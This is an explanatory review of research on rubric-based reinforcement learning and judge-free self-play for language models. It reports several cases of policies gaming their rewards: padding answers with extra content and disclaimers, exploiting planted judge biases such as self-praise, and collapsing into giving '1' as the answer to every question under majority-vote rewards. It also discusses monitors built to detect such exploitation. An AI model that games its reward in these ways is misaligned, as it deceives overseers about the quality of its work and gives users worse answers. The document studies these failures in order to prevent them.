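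### Three ways of being too generous

For each undeserved credit, GPT-5.4 read the judge's explanation and the panel's objections, then described the error in one sentence. The researchers sorted 53,447 such cases into three types. The examples below are invented and refer to a reply to the patient with a tight chest.

| Type of error | Share | The criterion | The reply that gets credit anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
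| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names three warning signs and explains each | Names three signs and explains one |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the patient should not drive to hospital | Says only to call an ambulance |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that the tightness could be angina | Mentions heart problems in general |

The judge's instructions were already to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and at every stage of training. A stronger judge apparently makes fewer of the same mistakes. Rubric authors can prevent the largest group by splitting compound criteria into single statements, but this would not stop a judge from accepting "heart problems" for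 "angina".

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, and many developers can't do it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble that needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each token of those answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it found the same tokens without the rubric:

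gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the difference, which the researchers call the self-internalization gap, is −0.5. A gap closer to zero means the policy would write much the same answer without the rubric, so it has learned to anticipate the rubric's criteria. When the gap stops shrinking, the policy is no longer learning to meet those criteria, regardless of how the judge's score changes.

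In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. In the weak-judge runs, the training judge's score rose until the end or very nearly, so it didn't indicate when to stop. The practical benefit of using the gap was small, though it would be larger in a run that collapsed. On the medical prompts, stopping when the gap peaked would have lowered panel reward by at most 0.13% across the three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

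The gap also can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out, because it measures how well the policy anticipates the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though those policies had a fault of this kind.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The same three frontier models compared answers from the starting model and from the medical policy trained with the strong judge on 500 prompts, both with the rubric and without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, they preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the starting model when they didn't.

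The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Training with a stronger judge reduced the decline in quality but did not eliminate it. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

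However, the judges without a rubric might have penalised length less if their instructions had been different. They were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Two of the five qualities they rated before giving an overall mark, conciseness and relevance, also penalise padding. The same policy declined much less on HealthBench conversations, where its overall rating was 4.41, against 4.64 for the starting model. No doctors took part in either comparison, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Still, a preference for short answers would not easily explain a drop of 0.85 in factual correctness.

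### Why the rubrics favoured long answers

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 rubric criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in a good answer, but can hardly list every way an answer could mislead or go off topic.

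*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows the result in a rubric from the same collection. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and one sentence would answer it. The rubric has 16 criteria. Some ask for a brief reply that keeps to the age range. Others ask for a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two names for the condition, each used at least twice. A policy can't satisfy all of these, and more of the criteria call for extra text than for brevity.

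A rubric can reward adding claims to an answer even when the longer answer will probably contain a mistake. Suppose a rubric has 100 points, 4 of them for making no factual errors, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right. An answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of being free of errors, and one with 30 claims has a 21% chance. The extra 20 claims therefore lose about 1.5 points on average. If they also satisfy two more criteria worth 3 points each, they gain 6 points, so the longer answer scores about 4.5 points higher on average.

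The policy behaved as this predicts. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5% of the content criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the criteria for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Across checkpoints for the same prompt, answers that met more content criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the number of criteria met. The policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims, while each claim was about as reliable as before. The extra mistakes may still matter to a patient, since a single wrong dose can be harmful even if the rest of the answer is correct.

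These are correlations from single training runs, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause. They suggest changing the weights, adding penalties or revising the rubric during training to see whether the answers improve. Long answers may not be inevitable, since answers in the small *Autorubric* experiment became shorter as the rubric score rose. But Mahmoud and colleagues' finding casts doubt on many of the gains in earlier studies, because 76% of HealthBench's weight is on content that should be present.

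### Planting a bias and watching it spread

Establishing a cause requires a judge whose faults are known in advance. Egashira and colleagues had done this for a checker of sums. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did it for rubrics, with a test environment called CHERRL. An ordinary judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second judge looks for one planted feature. The policy trains on

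reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. Because the software records the two parts separately, anyone can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the rubric.

The planted features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a set format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, taking between 68 and 478 steps.

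Wang and colleagues explain the variation by how often the feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They measured this with an odds ratio, the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does. If 20% of good answers and 33% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.5, so the ratio is about 0.5.

| Planted feature | Instruction-following: odds ratio | Instruction-following: exploitation begins | HealthBench: odds ratio | HealthBench: exploitation begins |
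|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | – | Never |
| Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | – | Never | 1.02 | Step 68 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the favored feature was already more common in good answers. Ordinary training makes such a feature more common anyway, and the bonus speeds this up. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is worrying because it suggests that policies trained with real judges will first find biases toward features that look like quality, such as thoroughness.

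After a policy found a bias, it amplified the bias faster when the feature was easier to produce. When asked, Qwen3-4B included the chosen words every time but used the format only 66% of the time, and the format spread more slowly than the other features.

Exploitation also had a cost. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The self-praising policy from the instruction-following data lost nearly 10 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions, compared with the policy trained without a bias. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, it scored 2 points higher. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have thought the training a success. (The Rubicon team had to veto self-praise that nobody had planted.)

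Wang and colleagues also built an agent that estimates when exploitation began by reading the training log, without access to the separate rewards. Its estimate was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the runs. This suggests that a developer should compare early answers with late ones, since any single late answer may look fine. However, the team tested the agent only on runs with a single bias, and real judges have many overlapping biases.

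### Criteria that separate the best answers

One response to these problems is to write better rubrics. *Chasing the Tail* (Junkai Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory about which improvements matter. It argues that reward hacking comes mainly from errors in ranking the best answers.

Their theorem concerns the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. This policy makes an answer with proxy reward u more probable in proportion to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting model's answers, and that the proxy scores are spread the same way but may be in the wrong order. The average true quality after training is then

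∫₀¹ g(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where g(u) is the true quality of the answers that the proxy scores at u. The exponential gives nearly all the weight to answers with high proxy scores. With β at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| How the proxy ranks the answers | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|
| All in the correct order | 0.90 |
| The worse half in reverse order | 0.90 |
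| The better half in reverse order | 0.60 |

The average before training is 0.50. Confusing good answers with excellent ones removes three-quarters of the gain, while confusing bad answers with terrible ones does almost no harm because the policy soon stops writing either kind.

The theorem assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers, which is the kind of error Mahmoud and colleagues found. The result is still a sound reason to care about the top of the range.

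To write rubrics that can tell the best answers apart, the team starts with a rubric drafted by GPT-4.1 and a pool of answers from strong models. The software scores the answers with this rubric and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for what distinguishes them and adds or sharpens a criterion, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to say that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them had done.

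The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with each kind of rubric. Without using a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared the resulting models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the fully trained version of the same model.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate against Qwen3-8B (%) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.8 | 17.2 |
| First draft | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4 | 29.1 |
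| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers from varied models | 34.4 | 35.1 |

In longer runs, policies trained with first-draft rubrics or rubrics refined on a single pair of answers peaked early and then declined fast, while those trained with the most refined rubrics declined much later. Refinement only slightly improved the ranking of strong answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, scoring with the first-draft rubric gave the same winner as GPT-4.1 in 40.3% of cases, compared with 47.9% for the most refined rubric, with ties counted as wrong.

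The rising win rates seem to contradict Mahmoud and colleagues, whose trained policy lost to its starting model when judges had no rubric. The most likely explanation is that Qwen3-8B-Base had not yet learned to be a good assistant and could gain a lot from almost any sensible reward, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already had that training. If so, rubric training improves a weak model more safely than one already trained as an assistant. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. This was a deliberate choice to keep the standards consistent, but it leaves open whether any other judge would prefer the answers.

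### Ignoring part of the rubric at each step

Yang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for each prompt at every training step. They score all 16 rollouts for that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Tests always use the full rubric.

The idea comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. A stock heading that satisfies one criterion earns nothing at the steps when that criterion is missing. But as Yang and colleagues prove, every criterion keeps its relative weight on average (before GRPO's division by the standard deviation), so the incentive to use the heading remains. The method changes the noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. The researchers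 offer this as a motivation and don't claim to have established how the method works.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers on two tests, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. These are Claude's scores:

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
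| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the decline in science is far steeper than any Mahmoud and colleagues saw. Late in training, every science answer from the policy trained without dropout ran to the length limit, and many consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout reduced the decline but hardly changed the peak, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would do about as well without it. It is useful to a developer who can't afford a second judge to identify the peak.

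Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. For a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, two runs that ignored half the criteria scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric. The larger policy's 1.9-point gain in medicine is therefore weak evidence, while the 7.0-point gain in science is harder to dismiss.

A refinement called block dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is independently removed with 50% probability, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time, so the policy is usually still rewarded for meeting that requirement. Removing them as a block raises the chance of losing all three to 50%. The reported advantage over ordinary dropout is 0.8 to 2.8 points, which is again within the difference between those two runs.

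### Giving the judge less to decide

Another approach uses a program instead of a judge wherever a program can make the decision. Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei developed it for questions about images, where an answer often contains both exact values and looser descriptions (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, 2026). If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model copies that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't supply what the answer left out. If the criterion needs interpretation, a judge decides without seeing the image, because it might otherwise credit the answer with details it got from the image.

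This targets the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued, especially implied content and loose matches. For the bicarbonate question, the model would copy out 780 mEq and the program would reject it, even if the surrounding explanation sounded sensible. Yu and colleagues also cancel the whole reward if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, so extra detail can't make up for a serious mistake.

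When Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was trained on each of three collections of questions, the method raised its average score over 15 tests from RLVR's 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These are modest gains on tasks that mostly have definite answers. They show that adding criteria to a checker can help, but they are little evidence about essays or medical advice, where the judge would still have to score most criteria.

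The most radical option is to train without a judge. Like Xia and colleagues' method, rubric-guided self-distillation trains the policy to imitate a copy of itself that can see the rubric, but it uses no judge's marks. Mahmoud and colleagues' measurements suggest how much there might be to gain. Their untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Reinforcement learning with the weak judge never raised the policy's score above 0.38.

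Much of that difference must come from facts in the rubric, which the policy won't have when it answers a new question. Because the policy learns by imitation, it has no judge to exploit, but the copy it imitates still writes its answers to fit the rubric. If the rubric lists sixteen points about a child's elbow, the copy will try to cover all sixteen, and the policy will learn to do the same.

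## Can self-play work without an outside check?

Rubric-guided self-distillation needs no judge, but someone still has to write the rubrics. Some forms of self-play remove that requirement too. They train a model on questions that have a right answer, but without an answer key, Python interpreter or source document to check against. The reward has to come from the model's own attempts, usually through a vote among their answers.

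### Rewarding the commonest answer

With a majority-vote reward, the policy answers a question several times and the software finds the most common final answer. Rollouts that gave this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then updates the policy as usual.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Anyone who forgets to subtract the six gets 53. Here are two possible groups of eight rollouts:

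| Answers in the group | Winner of the vote | Advantage for 47 | Advantage for 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 five times; 53, 46 and 48 once each | 47 (right) | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 53 five times; 47, 46 and 48 once each | 53 (wrong) | −1.29 | +0.77 |

When the correct answer, 47, wins, training works exactly as it would with an answer key. If 53 wins instead, training reinforces a common mistake and discourages the only right answer. Both groups contain five rewards of 1 and three of 0, so nobody can tell from the rewards which case has occurred.

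Voting magnifies the model's existing tendency. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer, a vote among nine attempts is right 73% of the time. If that 60% drops to 40%, the vote is right only 27% of the time. The odds are better when mistakes are scattered over many answers, because the right answer can then win with far fewer than half the votes.

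### What voting has achieved

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), gave the best-known demonstration. They trained models on the questions of a test, without the answers, and then scored them on the same test. For each question, the policy wrote 64 answers for the vote, and the software used 32 of them for the update. These are some of the scores before and after training (AMC is another American mathematics competition):

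| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The policy became more accurate than the starting model's own majority answers, even though those answers supplied the first rewards. On AMC, single answers from a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored over 20 points higher than the starting model's majority vote among 16 answers. The policy's votes improved as the policy did. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also raised its scores on the others, so it hadn't simply memorised answers.

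Random rewards would also bring some of the Qwen2.5-Math gains, so those results are weaker evidence for the method. Some of the gain may also come from the models learning to finish their answers within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model's answers shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620. The Llama model's average gain of 8.2 points is better evidence, since Llama models gained little from random rewards.

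Zuo and colleagues also explain why voting works on AIME even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start. When the vote picks a wrong answer, any rollout with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a zero, which they call a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers were so scattered that 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

That percentage can be misleading, because most rewards can be correct while training still reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, two give 53, and the other six each give a different answer. Six of the eight rewards are correct, because those six wrong answers earn nothing, but the two rollouts that give 53 are rewarded. With an answer key, all eight rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question, which is better than learning a mistake.

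An experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that correct votes do not fully explain the gains. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 32 questions chosen so that the most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. As with random rewards, the training must have strengthened some general behavior that helped on other questions.

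### When the model also writes the questions

TTRL uses questions that people wrote. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes those as well. It starts with two copies of the same base model and trains them separately, one as a proposer, which writes the questions, and the other as a solver, which learns from its own majority votes. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning.

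The proposer in R-Zero gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% sure of its answer, and it is penalised for repeating questions. This keeps the questions challenging, but it also favours questions where the vote is least reliable. If the solver's attempts are split evenly between two answers, chance decides the winner. A proposer could also produce an even split by writing a question with two reasonable readings, much like the hypothetical proposer described by Wei and colleagues, which writes tests that fail at random.

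Self-Questioning Language Models, another 2025 method, likewise scores the solver by majority vote. According to He and colleagues, it rewards the proposer for questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. Meta's Language Self-Play uses a separate reward model to score answers, so it doesn't test whether self-play works without an outside check, though it is often grouped with these methods.

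All these results come from short runs. TTRL went through AIME's 30 questions 80 times and MATH-500 ten times, for totals of 2,400 and 5,000 questions, counting repeats. VentureBeat reported that R-Zero's gains built up over three rounds, with a clear jump after the first, and reached 5.5 points in mathematics for Qwen3-8B-Base. The later rounds helped, but three rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue through a tenth. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, trained its solver for 100 steps.

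### Full marks for answering "1"

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics questions and compared it with the same model trained on the true answers. At its best, the model trained with majority-vote rewards scored about twice as high as the starting model on tests it hadn't trained on. When the training questions came from MATH or past AIME papers, it matched the model trained on true answers.

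On the harder DAPO collection of about 17,400 questions, however, the policy collapsed after 400 to 600 steps, while the one trained on true answers kept improving. Until then, the two had improved equally fast, and the policy that collapsed had reached about 75% of the other's final score. With 16 questions per step, its peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, roughly halfway through the first pass.

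As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the policy's distance from the starting model both jumped. By step 1,200, the policy was answering every question with a 1 surrounded by random words. Its whole reply to a question about perfect squares was "espionage" followed by the answer 1. All the rollouts received full reward because they gave the same answer.

The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO. On MATH, which is easier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed too once training went past two full passes.

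### Why agreement wins

A majority-vote reward depends only on whether a policy's answers agree, and the easiest way to make them agree is to ignore the question and always give the same answer. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. A policy that answers each problem correctly in 90% of its attempts gets an average reward of 0.9, which is less than the 1.0 it would get by answering "1" to every problem.

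He and colleagues worked out how training strengthens the leading answer to a single question. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the current majority answer. If training fully maximised the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, that probability would become

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. An actual training step raises the share by less. In the formula, the increase doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same process in TTRL, where a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote in each round.

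He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer to a question never changes during training, the policy ends up always giving that answer. If this held for every question, accuracy would settle at the starting model's majority-vote score. TTRL ended well above that score and the DAPO run ended far below it, so the majority answers to some questions must have changed in both runs, and the proof cannot fully account for either result.

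The majority answers can change because all the questions share one set of parameters, so training on one affects the answers to others. Sometimes this helps. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six questions, using a related reward for confidence. The most highly rewarded answer was usually wrong, but the training still corrected the model's answers to two unseen questions. Shared parameters can also spread a shortcut. On a hard question with scattered answers, a small number such as 1 might win with only a few votes, and a general habit of answering 1 would then be rewarded on every question. Nobody has traced the collapse to its start, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits Shafayat et al.'s observation that harder questions bring collapse sooner.

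The number of different questions also matters. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO. The policy stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions but learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. On a small set, the policy soon settles on one answer per question, all the rewards become equal, and training has no further effect. A large set keeps producing new disagreements, so the policy gains more from a habit that removes them all at once. TTRL's training sets were mostly small, which may be why it avoided collapse.

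Other ways of rewarding a model's confidence also failed. When He and colleagues rewarded the probability of the whole answer, answers became very short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest methods to decline.

The starting model also affects when collapse happens. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. He et al. suggest using the number of steps before collapse to choose which base model to train, since this test needs no answer key and used less than a fifth of the tokens.

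### Putting off the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three countermeasures. The simplest was to stop training at the peak, which they could find using the true answers to 1% of the DAPO questions, about 170. This works well, but those answers are an outside check, even though the policy never trains on them.

In another experiment, the starting model voted on every question once, before training, and the majority answers were kept as a fixed answer key. The policy did about as well as with fresh votes, and training was much more stable because the policy could no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer. But a fixed key never improves, so the policy loses the benefit that TTRL gets from better votes.

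Finally, they trained only on the easiest third of the questions, which they chose without an answer key by taking those on which the starting model's answers agreed most often. The policy didn't collapse in three passes, and it did about as well as one trained on all the questions with true answers. But three passes over a third of the questions is the same amount of training as one pass over all of them, and the reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little to learn. The researchers accept that the policy could still collapse later.

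He and colleagues combined the most stable settings they could find for majority voting, but their policy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the DAPO dataset. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes tracking, for each question, how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, and intervening when the right answer seems likely to disappear. These measurements can detect unstable votes, but they can't show whether a stable vote is correct.

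### Checking the questions but not the answers

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that researchers have focused too much on the reward. Self-play with a proposer also needs a rule for deciding which questions enter training, and the paper tests the reward and this rule separately.

The main task, taken from Absolute Zero, was to predict the output of a Python program. Qwen3-4B-Base acted as both proposer and solver for up to 700 steps. When a filter was on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When the filter was off, anything in a readable format could enter.

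The solver's reward was based either on the program's real output or on agreement, measured as the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same answer. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed more often. The software identified failures by comparing the solver's answers with either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

The researchers repeated all their experiments in a toy language that the base model had never seen, with 15 operations such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one whole-number result. This removes a possible explanation for collapse in Python, where a program's printed output can vary from run to run.

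| Filter | Proposer scored against | Solver scored by | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
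| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, a solver rewarded only for agreement did almost as well as one rewarded for correct answers, as long as the filter was used. Without the filter, every policy collapsed, and the same happened on tests of writing programs and of finding inputs. When agreement was the reward, nearly all the rollouts agreed on wrong answers within about 200 steps.

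When the solver was rewarded for matching a program's real output, training failed for a different reason. The training pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays decimals, so even a good prediction could count as wrong. This is a better explanation for why the policy stopped learning than for why accuracy fell from 14% to almost nothing.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable and that no reward can do so without one. The toy-language results support only part of this. Without the filter, only the solvers rewarded for agreement got clearly worse, while those rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level. The test had 150 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.04, so even the filtered runs' improvement from 0.53 to around 0.61 is uncertain.

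The filter is also an outside check, because it runs each program and the model's opinion can't change the result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that self-play can work without one. It does show that, for this task and this length of training, checking that a question has a definite answer was enough, even when nobody told the solver the answer.

Even with this kind of filter, training may eventually collapse. DAPO's questions have known whole-number answers and should pass any such filter, yet policies trained on them by voting still collapsed. The length of training may explain the difference. Pu and colleagues' solver saw 5,600 questions over 700 steps, at eight per step, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' policy peaked only after seeing at least 6,400. But the filtered runs were longer when counted in steps, so the nature of the task may matter too.

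### Letting some bad questions through

Pu and colleagues then weakened the filter gradually by letting in a fixed percentage of the programs that failed the check. They rewarded the solver for agreement and used the proposer's claimed output as the standard for the proposer's own reward.

| Failed programs let in | Accuracy at predicting Python output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
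| 40% | 0.004 |

The share of bad programs in the pool depends on how many the proposer produces as well as on how many the filter lets in. If half of the proposed programs are bad and the filter lets in 5% of the bad ones, about 5% of the pool is bad. If nine in ten are bad, the same filter leaves a pool that is 31% bad. A filter that used to be adequate can therefore become inadequate when the proposer starts producing a larger share of bad programs.

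The problem appeared in the training data long before it appeared in the test results. On the training questions, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 with the strict filter to 0.44 when 5% of failures got through, while test accuracy barely changed. An average over a wider mix of tests reacted even more slowly. When 40% of failures got through, the policy could no longer predict Python output at all, but that average was still slightly above its starting level.

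Another run casts doubt on the exact thresholds. The researchers used the strict filter for 150 steps and then let in 5% of failures. At step 500 this policy scored 0.481, compared with 0.686 for one that kept the strict filter. Yet letting in 5% from the start had done almost no harm. Either loosening the filter late does more harm than loosening it from the start, which would be surprising, or single runs vary a lot.

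Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement unexpectedly collapsed faster in Python when the proposer's reward used real outputs. Pu and colleagues think this proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can agree more easily. In the toy language, however, the solver paired with this kind of proposer ended with the higher score, 0.38 compared with 0.18, so the effect may not be general.

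A drawback of the strict filter is that less than 1% of what the proposer wrote entered the pool late in training. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, more slowly while it practised on old problems, and hardly at all after step 440. Letting in more failed programs didn't help. The researchers recommend adding outside problems from time to time, but this gives up some of the independence that self-play was supposed to provide.

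### Documents, tools and self-checking

Several methods provide a partial outside check. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer writes questions from a large collection of documents, and the solver answers without seeing them. For example, if a document says that a volcano erupted in 1902 and 1929, the proposer might ask how many years passed between the eruptions and record 27 as the answer. The solver can't change that answer by agreeing with itself. The documents also supply facts that are new to both roles. *SPICE* reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents.

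This check is weaker than running a program, because a model still has to read the document. If the proposer subtracts wrongly and records 37, the solver gets rewarded for answering 37 too. The document may also be wrong.

*SPELL* (2025) applies self-play to long texts. The model gets several documents and writes a question, an answer and the reasoning that leads to it. Its instructions require one clear answer that depends on all the documents together. These instructions serve the same purpose as Pu and colleagues' filter, but the model may still write a question with two readings and not notice, whereas Python can reject a program that gives two different outputs.

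A tool can also correct a vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to check the answers before the vote decides the reward, so a wrong answer can lose even when it is the most common one. For the question about multiples of 3 and 5, a short program could count the numbers and return 47. However, the check still depends on the model understanding the question. If the model misreads "or" as "and", its program will count the wrong numbers.

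The weakest form of check is to ask the model whether its answer is right. He et al. tried this on Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, then partly recovered. The policy's true success rate kept rising throughout. The base model failed to learn with one of the two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version learned with both. Countdown is an unusually favourable case, though, because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic, which a model can do even when the puzzle is too hard for it to solve. On most mathematics problems, a model that makes a mistake is also likely to approve it.

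### Removing the check by degrees

A decisive experiment would run several times longer than any of these and remove the outside check gradually. Python problems would suit it, because the researchers could know every answer while hiding any number of them from the training software. Python would check the answers to all the questions in one run, and to half, a tenth, a hundredth and none in others, with majority votes deciding the rest. Another set of runs would vary the filter on questions in the same way. Pu and colleagues have begun to vary the filter, but their runs were short and they didn't vary the share of checked answers.

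Each run should last at least 5,000 steps, five times as long as He and colleagues' most stable run. It should use tens of thousands of different questions, since a small set can hide the problem. The researchers would need to repeat each run, include a model from outside the Qwen family, and add a control with random rewards. They would measure both accuracy on held-out questions with known answers and how often the vote was right during training.

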